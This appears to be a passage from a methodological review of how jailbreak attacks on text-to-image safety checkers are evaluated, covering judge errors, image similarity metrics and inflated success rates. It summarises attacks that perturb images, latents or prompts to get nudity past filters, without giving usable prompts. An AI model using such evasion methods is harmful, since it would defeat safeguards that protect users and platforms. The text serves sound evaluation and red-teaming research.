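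A good result doesn't guarantee independence, because the released images may have been unusually hard to begin with. The evaluator should also compare the judge's labels with human labels on a random sample of released images. Attacks on input images have no exact pairs, because the clean input doesn't produce a prohibited picture. The nearest substitute is a set of prohibited images that the same generator made from direct requests with the safety checker switched off, matched as closely as possible to the attack images in subject and style. If the attack images are blurrier, this comparison can't separate the effect of the blur from that of the perturbation.

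Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, apply the same reasoning to a judge of text. They gave AI models images containing harmful requests in four layouts and had GPT-4o mini judge the written replies. One person then labelled 250 of the replies, so that the researchers could see whether the judge's error depended on the layout:

| Image layout | Replies | Kappa | Success according to judge | Success according to annotator |
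|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 69 | 0.68 | 52.2% | 59.4% |
| Request with padding | 64 | 0.59 | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| Request with random pictures | 59 | 0.58 | 61.0% | 57.6% |
| Request with related pictures | 58 | 0.50 | 58.6% | 62.1% |

Overall agreement was 80%, but the judge's errors ran in opposite directions for the two layouts. It understated success by 7.2 points for the request alone and overstated it by 3.4 points when random pictures surrounded the request, which would exaggerate the difference between the layouts by 10.6 points. On one model, Gemma 3 4B, the measured difference was about 35 points, so the conclusion that random pictures increased success still holds. If the measured difference had been only 10 points, these errors might have accounted for all of it.

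The sample deliberately included many borderline replies, where a judge errs most, so the distortion across all replies is probably smaller. With about 60 replies per layout and a single annotator, some of the variation may also be due to chance. The success rate from a second automated judge differed from the first judge's by about 2 points for the request alone but 18 points with random pictures, which is another reason for caution. An attack study could use the same design, with unperturbed images and two or three perturbation budgets in place of the layouts.

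### Different encoders and recompressed copies

Evaluators can reduce the risk of shared errors by adding a judge with a different encoder, such as NudeNet alongside a CLIP-based judge, or by using an encoder trained to resist perturbations. The researchers who attacked LAION's detector combined it with their own more robust detector and rejected an image if either flagged it. This reduces misses but adds false alarms, so in an attack study it is safer to have people review the images on which the judges disagree.

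NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's checker often disagreed in Quaye and colleagues' prompt study, which used no perturbations, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a perturbation fooled one of the judges. Comparing the judges on the unperturbed references shows how much disagreement is normal. People should also check some images on which the judges agree, because different encoders can fail on the same blurry picture.

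Another safeguard is to run the judge on both the original image and a recompressed copy. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may disrupt a perturbation while leaving the visible content intact. If the judge passes the original but flags the copy, the original may have fooled it, and a person should review the image. Recompression probably works best against changes made directly to the finished image. When the attack perturbs an input or a latent, the generator may have built the misleading features into the picture, and compression won't remove them.

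An attacker can also design a perturbation to survive compression, so the judge may still be wrong when it gives the same verdict on the original and compressed copies. Heavy compression lowers image quality and may cause the judge to miss prohibited content it would otherwise catch. Evaluators should therefore fix the compression level in advance and apply it to the reference images too. People should still rate the original file, because that is what a user would receive.

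## What image similarity metrics can and cannot confirm

An evaluator who doubts the judges can try using an image similarity metric instead. If people have already found the reference image prohibited, and the perturbed image looks the same, then the perturbed image is prohibited too. A metric can check whether the images in thousands of pairs look the same with almost no effort.

Both premises can fail. Suppose that a share $a$ of the reference images were never prohibited, and that in a share $b$ of the pairs the perturbation removed the prohibited content. Then

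$$\text{share still prohibited} \ge 1 - a - b$$

If 5% of the reference images are not actually prohibited and perturbation removes the prohibited content from another 3%, at least 92% of the perturbed images are still prohibited. A similarity metric can't show how many references are prohibited. People have to label them to estimate that, because the safety checker may have blocked some by mistake. The metric can help estimate how often perturbation removes the content, but only if a high score reliably means that the content survived.

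A low score proves little in either case. A nude covered in visible noise is still a nude.

The metrics differ in what they compare the perturbed image with:

| Metric | Reference it needs | Score for more similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest or total pixel change | The original image, aligned pixel by pixel | Lower |
| PSNR | The original image, aligned | Higher |
| SSIM | The original image, aligned | Higher, up to 1 |
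| LPIPS | The original image, aligned | Lower, down to 0 |
| CLIP similarity | Any image, or a text | Higher, up to 1 |
| FID | A whole set of images | Lower, down to 0 |

### Pixel changes and PSNR

Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the colour values of the original and the perturbed image, on a scale from 0 to 255, and let $n$ be the number of values. The largest and the total pixel change are

$$\|y-x\|_\infty = \max_i |y_i - x_i|, \qquad \|y-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i)^2}$$

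PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, turns the mean squared change into decibels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

For images of one size, PSNR contains the same information as the total change. A paper that reports both has reported one measurement twice.

A budget of 8/255 guarantees a minimum PSNR. No squared change can exceed 64, so the PSNR is at least $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/64)$, or 30.1 dB.

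Now take a 512 by 512 image in which everything explicit fits into a region of 64 by 64 pixels, and blur that region until nobody can tell what it shows. Suppose the mean squared change there is 2,500 and the rest of the image stays the same. The region is 1/64 of the image, so the overall mean squared change is 39.1 and the PSNR is 32.2 dB. The image that lost its explicit content gets a better score than one that kept it under faint noise:

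| | Change of 8 levels everywhere | Blurred region |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR of the whole image | 30.1 dB | 32.2 dB |
| PSNR of the 64 by 64 region | 30.1 dB | 14.2 dB |
| Largest pixel change | 8 | At least 50 |
| Explicit content | Probably still visible | Gone |

The largest pixel change reveals the blur, because a mean squared change of 2,500 requires at least one value to change by 50 or more. PSNR also reveals it if the evaluator computes it only on the region that matters. Annotators can mark that region on the reference image, or NudeNet's detector can propose it for nudity. A small maximum change still doesn't prove that the prohibited content remains visible, since faint symbols can vanish within the perturbation budget.

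### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows that slide across both images. For a pair of windows $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows.

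That average dilutes local damage just as PSNR does. With the common 11-by-11-pixel window, only about 2% of windows overlap the blurred region in the example, so the image would score about 0.98 even if all of those windows scored 0. For comparison, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean SSIM of 0.892 for perturbations with a budget of 8/255.

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what a neural network extracts from the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

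$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \right\|_2^2$$

LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify pictures. At each layer $l$, the network produces a feature vector for every position $(h,w)$ on a grid of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. LPIPS scales each vector to length 1, which gives $\hat{y}$, and subtracts one image's vectors from the other's. It then multiplies the differences by weights $w_l$, squares and adds the results, averages over positions and sums over layers. LPIPS therefore averages over the picture too, though the dilution is harder to calculate because features in later layers depend on large areas.

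The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted patches was closer to the original and collected 484,000 answers, which took about three seconds each. In a second test, people saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each and said whether they were the same or different.

On average across six test sets of the first kind, one person's judgments matched other people's 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Plain pixel distance matched people's judgments 63.2% of the time, SSIM 63.1%, and three classification networks 67.0% to 68.9% before any weighting.

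The people whose answers shaped LPIPS judged image patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Zhang and colleagues chose this size partly to keep high-level meaning from influencing the answers. This makes sense for a metric of visual quality, but it means these people were not asked whether a picture still showed the same thing. A low LPIPS score is therefore much better evidence that two images look similar up close than that the perturbed image is still explicit.

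### How well the scores match human ratings

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, tested 17 metrics, including two versions of their own, against existing human ratings. The first two columns below give rank correlations, where 1 means the metric and the raters put the images in the same order. The last column shows how often the metric picked the image people preferred in 24,623 pairs of distorted images with almost equal PSNR.

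| Metric | Ordinary distortions (mean of four datasets) | Output of restoration and generative networks | Pairs with almost equal PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.760 | 0.255 | 48.7% |
| SSIM | 0.749 | 0.363 | – |
| LPIPS (VGG network) | 0.802 | 0.612 | 65.3% |
| DISTS | 0.900 | 0.704 | 74.4% |
| JLD | 0.926 | 0.624 | 76.0% |

DISTS extends LPIPS with a measure of texture, and JLD is the team's own metric. PSNR and SSIM work tolerably well on ordinary distortions such as noise and compression, but poorly on images produced by neural networks, which are closer to an image generator's output.

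In one pair, a brightened photo and a version with lens blur had equal PSNR, but people rated the brightened one 4.4 out of 5 and the blurred one 1.2. PSNR therefore can't distinguish blur, which can hide content, from brightening, which usually doesn't.

LPIPS also depends on image size. When Saini and colleagues rescored one dataset at 512 pixels instead of 256, the correlation between LPIPS and human ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.661. A threshold chosen on small images may therefore not suit larger ones.

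These ratings concern ordinary damage, and the evidence on adversarial changes is mixed. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked online workers how visible seven kinds of adversarial perturbation were at several sizes, and found that LPIPS correlated well with their answers for all seven. But *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people on small changes and found that no pixel norm fitted their perception, and neither did SSIM or distances between a deep network's embeddings. Both results could be right, since a metric may rank mild and severe attacks correctly but still be unreliable near the point where people begin to notice a change.

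### Can people see adversarial changes?

Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ greatly in how visible their changes are. For *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each looked at 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that only half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick those 20. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

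These figures are rankings, not detection rates. Every image was perturbed and participants had to pick half, so the four figures had to average about 50%. In a separate test that mixed 25 perturbed images with 25 clean ones, participants identified 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Those results can't be interpreted without the false alarm rate, because someone who can't see any difference but calls 42% of all images perturbed would also identify about 42% of the perturbed ones.

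Perturbation budgets are also uninformative when an attack changes colours or textures instead of adding noise. In a user study for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), relaxing the limit on an ordinary noise attack cut the rate at which people preferred the adversarial image from 0.497 to 0.332. For a colour attack, the rate fell from 0.476 to 0.437, which wasn't a significant drop.

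*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, however, collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people and found that they could tell when images had been modified by each of the six attacks tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The older result shows that people may not mind a colour change much, though they may still notice it.

Visible artefacts also appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably, according to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019).

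None of this shows whether the perturbed images still depict the same content, which Fazlija and colleagues treat as a separate condition in their definition of an adversarial example. One condition requires that people give the perturbed image the same label as the original. Another requires that the average rating of how modified the images look stays within a set tolerance of the rating for originals, and they used 0.2 points. All six attacks failed the rating condition, but they could still have met the labeling condition. Researchers who run a visibility study should therefore also ask participants what each image shows.

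### When the metrics disagree

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested two attacks that make detectors mistake generated images for real photographs. With a budget of 3/255, both attacks had a mean SSIM of about 0.96, so they would have seemed equally subtle by SSIM alone, but their LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other.

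Demchenko and colleagues describe the second attack as more apparent, but they rely on the scores, not on human ratings. The attack's objective includes maximising the LPIPS distance between the perturbed image and a reconstruction of it, so the attack may have changed the features that LPIPS measures more than it changed the picture's appearance. LPIPS can also understate visible changes. In the same comparison, JPEG compression scored lower than the attacks despite what the team calls significant artefacts.

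Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, perturbed harmless photos so that safety models would reject them, and Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, perturbed photos of people so that video generators couldn't animate them properly:

| Source | Budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demchenko and colleagues, first attack | 3/255 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
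| Demchenko and colleagues, second attack | 3/255 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* | 8/255 | 0.892 | 0.067 |
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* | 8/255 | – | 0.209 |
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* | 16/255 | – | 0.312 |
| Vu and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The smallest budget has the best SSIM and the worst LPIPS. The spread probably comes partly from different attacks, and may also come from different image sizes or versions of LPIPS. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* calls both of its LPIPS scores low, but LPIPS has no common scale for judging whether 0.312 is low.

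A similarity score is more informative when compared with the scores of harmless edits to the same images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports an LPIPS of 0.006 for saving an image again as a high-quality JPEG, 0.067 for the perturbation, and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper notes that people can see the perturbation in a minority of images on close inspection.

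SSIM and LPIPS can also rank a method differently when it changes an image's colours. Vu and colleagues perturb the two colour channels of an image separately from its brightness. Their method had the worst SSIM of the six they compared, at 0.80, but its LPIPS was in the middle of the range. They argue that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour changes that people hardly notice, but they offer no human ratings to support this. Their method also alters coarse patterns in the image, so colour may not fully explain the low SSIM.

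The ratings that Saini and colleagues used partly support the argument. On one photo, colour noise and JPEG compression had almost the same PSNR, but people rated the colour noise 4.47 and the compression 1.66 on a scale from 0 to 9. On another photo, people preferred the compressed version, giving it 3.67 out of 5 and a colour-shifted version with the same PSNR only 1.47. LPIPS and DISTS both ranked that pair wrongly. So whether PSNR penalises a colour change too heavily depends on the kind of change.

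### CLIP similarity

CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two CLIP vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Some papers instead use the squared distance between the vectors, which equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$ if both have length 1. One of the vectors can come from text, so an evaluator can compute CLIP similarity without an original image. CLIP similarity also stays high when the pose or background changes, which would sharply lower a PSNR score.

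The drawback of this flexibility is that the score reflects general subject matter. If someone adds a swimsuit to a picture of a nude woman on a beach, the result stays close to the original in most respects, even though the edit removes what made the picture prohibited.

An attack can also move an image's vector without changing what people see. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* pushed harmless photos towards a collection of unsafe images in the vector space of a safety model's image encoder. The photos still showed street scenes and household objects, but the safety model Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected 78.4% of requests containing them when the perturbation budget was 8/255. An evaluator who measured similarity with that encoder would find the photos close to prohibited content.

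Photos perturbed against one safety model hardly affected the others, which rejected at most 3.7% of requests containing them. The researchers attribute this to the models' different image encoders, which is another reason to use an encoder that the attack didn't target.

### FID compares sets, not pictures

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far apart two sets of images are. A classification network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

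$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, used FID as a measure of "semantic similarity" for attacks with adversarial prompts. They generated 1,000 reference images of nudity with Stable Diffusion's safety checker off, then calculated how far each attack's images were from that set. The table gives their results against ESD, a version of the generator retrained to avoid nudity. Their "attack success rate" is in effect the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity, since ESD doesn't block images:

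| Attack | NudeNet success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack | 5.9% | 201.8 |
| Random characters | 38.0% | 150.4 |
| SneakyPrompt | 42.0% | 155.4 |
| P4D | 45.9% | 170.3 |
| UnlearnDiff | 51.0% | 144.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 53.3% | 152.5 |
| JPA (their own) | 67.2% | 131.1 |

The two measures agree on the best and the worst attack but rank those in between differently. Random characters had a better FID than SneakyPrompt, P4D and Ring-A-Bell but produced nudity less often than any of them.

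FID can't show that an image kept the meaning of its request, because it doesn't account for which image belongs to which prompt. Matching every output to the wrong prompt would leave the FID unchanged. FID also can't identify which images lost their prohibited content. A low FID shows that the set of outputs resembles the reference set overall in subject and style, which rules out, for example, an attack whose outputs are mostly noise.

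The number of images matters too. Ma and colleagues used 142 prompts for nudity. If each prompt gave one image, they estimated the covariance of 2,048 features from 142 images, far too few for a precise estimate.

### A small change to the input

When an attack perturbs an input image, papers often report its budget or PSNR. These describe the input. If $G$ is the generator, $x$ the input image and $\delta$ the perturbation, then the best general limit on the change in the output is

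$$\|G(x+\delta) - G(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

where $L$ is the most that the generator can magnify any change. For a large generator, nobody knows a value of $L$ small enough to be useful.

Vu and colleagues show how large the magnification can be. They limited the change to each input photo to 16/255 and measured the similarity between the generated video's frames and the clean photo, using vectors from an image encoder called DINO. For the video generator DynamiCrafter, the similarity fell from 0.622 to 0.167, and a video quality score fell from 0.794 to 0.047. For another generator, CogVideoX, the similarity fell only from 0.828 to 0.722 under the same limit. The perturbations were meant to ruin the videos, so these effects aren't typical.

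A similarity metric can still help if the clean input already leads to a prohibited output. In *MMA-Diffusion*, the generator turned clean pictures into nudes that the safety checker blocked, and the perturbation was meant to get the same edit past the checker. An evaluator can compare the image that passed with the blocked one if both runs start from the same random noise. When the clean input leads to something harmless, as in *Mirage*, a high similarity between the two outputs would mean the attack had failed.

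### Changed latents and starting noise

An attack on the latent representation often has a budget too, but Fazlija and colleagues point out that this budget does not limit the changes to pixels. Suppose the figure in the perturbed image has shifted to one side, so that the colour values differ from those of the decoded reference by 50 levels (root mean square) across the whole picture. The PSNR is then 14.2 dB, far below the 32.2 dB of the image whose explicit region was blurred away, even though the perturbed image still shows the same nude as the reference.

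When an attacker searches through starting noise until an image gets past the checker, there may be no original to compare it with, because each starting point produces a different picture and the attacker alters none of them. The evaluator could use a blocked image from the same prompt as the reference, but the score would then depend on which one they chose. Fazlija and colleagues restrict their definition to attacks that start from an existing image, because without one there is no original label to preserve. CLIP similarity to the prompt and FID can still be computed, but neither can confirm that a particular image is prohibited, so someone has to label the output directly.

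## How weak verification distorts reported success rates

Most shortcuts in verification make an attack look more successful than it was. A judge that misses prohibited images has the opposite effect. Both kinds of error can change which attack appears to work best.

### Counting released images as successes

The attack experiments by Jin and colleagues in *JailbreakDiffBench* show how much each stage of checking removes. All five attacks change the prompt, and none perturbs an image. GPT-4o mini screened the prompts, the multi-headed classifier screened the images, and GPT-4o acted as judge. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 400 prompts gave these results:

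| Attack | Bypass rate | Attack success rate (GPT-4o) | Human-verified success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| MMA-Diffusion (text version) | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% |

DACA, which has a language model reword the prompt, had a bypass rate seven times its human-verified rate, and PGJ's was nine times its human-verified rate. PGJ's bypass rate was also seven times SneakyPrompt's, but people confirmed more successes for SneakyPrompt. DACA had the highest bypass rate on all seven generators in the comparison, but SneakyPrompt had the highest human-verified rate on five of them.

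The gap should be much smaller when an attacker perturbs a finished image that people have already judged prohibited. An attacker who instead rewords a prompt or perturbs an input image depends on the generator to produce the prohibited content, and some generators can't do that well. *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* notes that Stable Diffusion 3.5's training data excluded pornography, and Yang and colleagues suspect that Midjourney's developers removed racist images from theirs. A high bypass rate on such a generator may only mean that it released many harmless pictures.

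For the attacks in the last three rows of the table, the bypass rate equals the attack success rate on every generator, which would mean that GPT-4o flagged all 367 released images. GPT-4o missed 14% of prohibited images in the same benchmark's ordinary test, so a perfect record is hard to believe. Perhaps the researchers counted an image as released for these attacks only if GPT-4o also flagged it. If so, the bypass rates of these three attacks aren't comparable with those of DACA and PGJ, though the success rates still are.

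### Rechecking only what the judge flagged

In Jin and colleagues' figures, most of the drop in the number of images counted as harmful happens before human review. GPT-4o rejected 195 of DACA's 228 released images, and human annotators then rejected only 1 of the other 33. Jin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that human annotators often don't confirm the released images as harmful.

Jin and colleagues specify in their supplement that the human-verified rate includes only images that GPT-4o also flagged, so it excludes the 195 images that GPT-4o rejected. From the published counts alone, DACA's true success rate could be anywhere from 8.00%, if none of the 195 was harmful, to 56.75%, if all of them were.

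The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range. If GPT-4o caught 86% of prohibited images here, as it did in the ordinary test, DACA's rate would be about 9.3%. PGJ's rate is less certain because GPT-4o may have missed look-alikes that people would have taken for blood. Having people label a random sample of the rejected images would narrow the range considerably.

### Stopping at a false success

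A weak success test can also make the attack itself worse. SneakyPrompt searches for a prompt until its own test reports a success. For *TokenProber*, researchers looked at the images behind those reported successes, using three generators and five safety checkers. Depending on the combination, 31% to 71% of the successes were false because the images showed nothing prohibited, and the average was 49%. (The paper's text gives 34%, which matches the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, and elsewhere 66%, which may be the same figure subtracted from 100%.)

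The researchers then made SneakyPrompt keep searching until a second classifier, trained on generated images, flagged the result. The average number of queries per reported success rose from about 9 to 44, and the average human-verified success rate rose from 18% to 26%. The original test had therefore exaggerated the attack's success and ended some searches that could have succeeded.

According to the same second classifier, only 2% to 10% of the reported successes for the researchers' own attack were false. Some of the improvement over SneakyPrompt may come from the attack itself rather than the better test.

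### Counting resemblance as success

In *Mirage*, Shi and colleagues count an output as a success only if its CLIP similarity to the target is at least 0.225 for a text target or 0.375 for an image target. They set these cut-offs at the lower end of the scores for successful generations with no safety checker in place, but don't explain how they decided which generations were successful. The cut-offs therefore reject only outputs that score lower than almost all of those generations.

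They used 100 text targets and 200 image targets. The table shows some of the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack and type of target | Safety checker | Released | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, text | NudeNet | 83.0% | 26.0% |
| SneakyPrompt, text | Stable Diffusion's | 85.0% | 39.0% |
| Mirage, text | NudeNet | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Mirage, image | NudeNet | 43.5% | 43.0% |
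| Mirage, image | Stable Diffusion's | 80.0% | 79.5% |

The similarity test removed more than half of SneakyPrompt's released images, so counting only releases would have greatly overstated that attack's success. For Mirage's image targets, the test removed one image out of 160 with Stable Diffusion's checker and one out of 87 with NudeNet. Either nearly all the released images matched their targets, or the cut-off was too low to reject those that didn't. The same cut-off had a larger effect on the generator Kandinsky 2.2, where it reduced Mirage's rate from 100% to 64% with Stable Diffusion's checker.

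CLIP similarity is a risky measure of this attack's success. Mirage perturbs the input image so that its CLIP vector moves towards the target's and away from those of the 20 sensitive concepts recovered from Stable Diffusion's checker. An output that kept the target's pose, room and lighting but lost the nudity would fit both aims. It would probably get past the checker, and it might well score above 0.375. Shi and colleagues show several outputs that closely match their targets, but chosen examples can't establish a success rate, and the paper's metrics include no human ratings.

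*TokenProber* notes that SneakyPrompt also searches for outputs with high CLIP similarity to the original request. The comparison between the two attacks may therefore be fairer than it first appears, even if both success rates are too high.

### More tries, more false alarms

Many studies, including *Mind the Gap*, generate several images per prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one image is both released and prohibited. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) defends this practice as realistic because users may generate several images from one prompt. Someone who needs only one explicit picture benefits from more tries, so a higher rate with four images than with one isn't an error in itself.

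The problem is that the judge's false alarms add up too, as in the earlier example of Q16 with ten images. With independent errors and a false positive rate of 3%, close to the rate for GPT-4o in Jin and colleagues' test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11.5% for 4 harmless images and 45.6% for 20. The table compares an attack that never works with one that produces a prohibited image 5% of the time. It assumes that the judge catches 90% of prohibited images and that every image is released:

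| Images per target | Useless attack, measured success | Working attack, true success | Working attack, measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 18.5% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 64.2% | 78.3% |

Few readers would take a 3% success rate as proof of a serious weakness, but a useless attack that scored 46% could easily seem strong.

Measured success rates usually rise more slowly with extra images per prompt than they would if each image were an independent try. Yang and colleagues tested text prompts on Stable Diffusion XL and used Q16 to judge the images. A weak older attack scored 10.43% with one image per prompt and 28.10% with four, whereas independent tries would have given 35.6%. Their own attack rose from 49.28% to 76.30%, so its rate fell from 4.7 times the older attack's to 2.7 times. Extra tries can make weak attacks look closer to strong ones even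 when every label is correct.

The stopping rule can also affect the reported success rate, because each image judged is another chance for a false positive. A study that continues until the judge flags something therefore has more chances for error than one that judges only the first released image.

Comparisons between attacks are also unfair if one gets more tries. In the *Mirage* experiments with image targets and Stable Diffusion's checker, an earlier attack by Chen, Dong and Xie scored 4.0% and Mirage scored 79.5%, but only Mirage could adjust its perturbation over repeated queries. Mirage scored only 7.5% without repeated queries, and the earlier attack scored 54.0% with them. Shi and colleagues report all four figures, which show that the extra queries accounted for most of the original gap.

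A fair test also gives the unmodified request as many tries as the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend this for attacks on language models. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one reply per request, none of their three automated judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, the three judges found at least one success for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests, respectively. In an informal review, one researcher put the figure at about 42%. Repetition alone produced real failures, and the judges' errors probably inflated the number. An attack that scored 50% with 100 tries might have been no more effective than repeating the unmodified request.

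### Starting from the wrong prompts

Some prompts in widely used collections don't ask for anything prohibited. Many studies use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection of 4,703 prompts. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel it, 36.3% of the prompts were safe or irrelevant, and another 35.1% raised only copyright issues. The share of sexual prompts fell from 17.7% under the original labels to 2.6%. Of 500 prompts from the message board 4chan, 371 were safe or irrelevant.

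Harmless prompts raise some measures of success and lower others. They usually pass the safety checker, which raises the bypass rate. If they can't lead to prohibited images, they lower the human-verified success rate, so even a perfect attack on a set with 36.3% harmless prompts would reach only 63.7%. If success means resembling the request, a harmless picture that matches a harmless prompt counts as an evasion. Shi and colleagues took their text targets from I2P but chose the 100 most toxic, which probably excluded most of the harmless prompts.

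These labels describe the prompts, though, not the images generated from them. Yang and colleagues describe I2P's prompts as prone to triggering explicit images unintentionally. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, automated judges flagged at least one of four images for an average of 61% of about 1,000 sexually themed I2P prompts. Some prompts that annotators called safe may therefore still produce prohibited images. Before an attack study begins, evaluators should generate images from the original prompts with the safety checker off and have people label the images.

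A starting set can also contain prohibited prompts that get through without any attack. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 without an attack and found that the rate of risky outputs averaged 67% across 14 categories with one image filter in place and 47% with Q16. An attack that scored 70% against the first filter might therefore have added only 3 points.

The averages don't show how much the rate varied between categories. With the first filter and no attack, it was 14% for explicit pornography but 90% for political figures. The filter was probably built mainly to detect nudity. If so, most political images got through because the filter didn't cover them, and they shouldn't count toward an attack's success rate.

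*TokenProber* used only the 325 of 1,104 prompts that every checker in the study blocked, to avoid counting successes that required no attack. That is a good rule, but people still need to confirm that each remaining prompt leads to prohibited content.

### Which attempts are in the denominator

Even when every image has the correct label, one set of results can give very different success rates. Yang and colleagues tried 50 adversarial prompts for adult content on Midjourney. The service accepted 22% of them, and 18% of the accepted prompts produced explicit images. The overall rate is the product:

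$$0.22 \times 0.18 = 0.0396$$

or 3.96%. In whole numbers, Midjourney accepted 11 prompts and 2 of those succeeded. The 50 prompts were ten versions each of five original requests, so there is a third way to count the same two successes:

| Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 accepted prompts | 18% |
| All 50 prompts | 4% |
| 5 original requests | 20% or 40% |

The last figure depends on whether both successes came from the same request.

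The first rate measures how often the content survives once a prompt has got through, the second how often an attempt works, and the third how often someone willing to try ten versions gets what they want. Results mislead when a paper or its readers treat the first or third as the second. The choice of rate can also reverse a comparison. Adult prompts succeeded slightly more often than racist ones among accepted prompts (18% against 15.79%), but much less often among all prompts (3.96% against 10%).

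The paper's headline success rate for Midjourney, 83.33%, is the share of the 30 original requests for which at least one of ten prompts worked. The paper's results by category imply that about 32% of all 300 prompts worked. Both rates count a prompt as successful if any of its four images succeeded, so each request had up to 40 chances to succeed.

The meaning of "bypass rate" also varies. *TokenProber* reports an average bypass rate of about 69% for its own attack, counting only images that people confirmed as prohibited. The 57.00% bypass rate for DACA includes 195 images that GPT-4o classified as harmless, so the two rates are not comparable.

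### The same mistakes in attacks on text

Researchers who attack text classifiers ran into these problems years earlier. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "ride" became "motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below 4 (agree).

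That question was worded to avoid a problem with earlier studies, which had often asked how similar the two texts were. People may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a word or two, even if the difference reverses the meaning. Asking raters how similar two images look carries the same risk.

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning, and added a grammar check. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Most of the drop came from the stricter similarity limits, and little from the grammar check. The stricter limits probably also ruled out some changes that people would have accepted, so the drop doesn't prove that most of the original successes were invalid.

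TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. When both methods used the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. Comparisons of image attacks could mislead in the same way if each attack uses its own perturbation budget or similarity cut-off.

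In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people correctly labeled 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of originals, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error. For five of the nine attacks, people mislabeled more than a quarter of the altered texts. For the other four, their accuracy didn't differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals.

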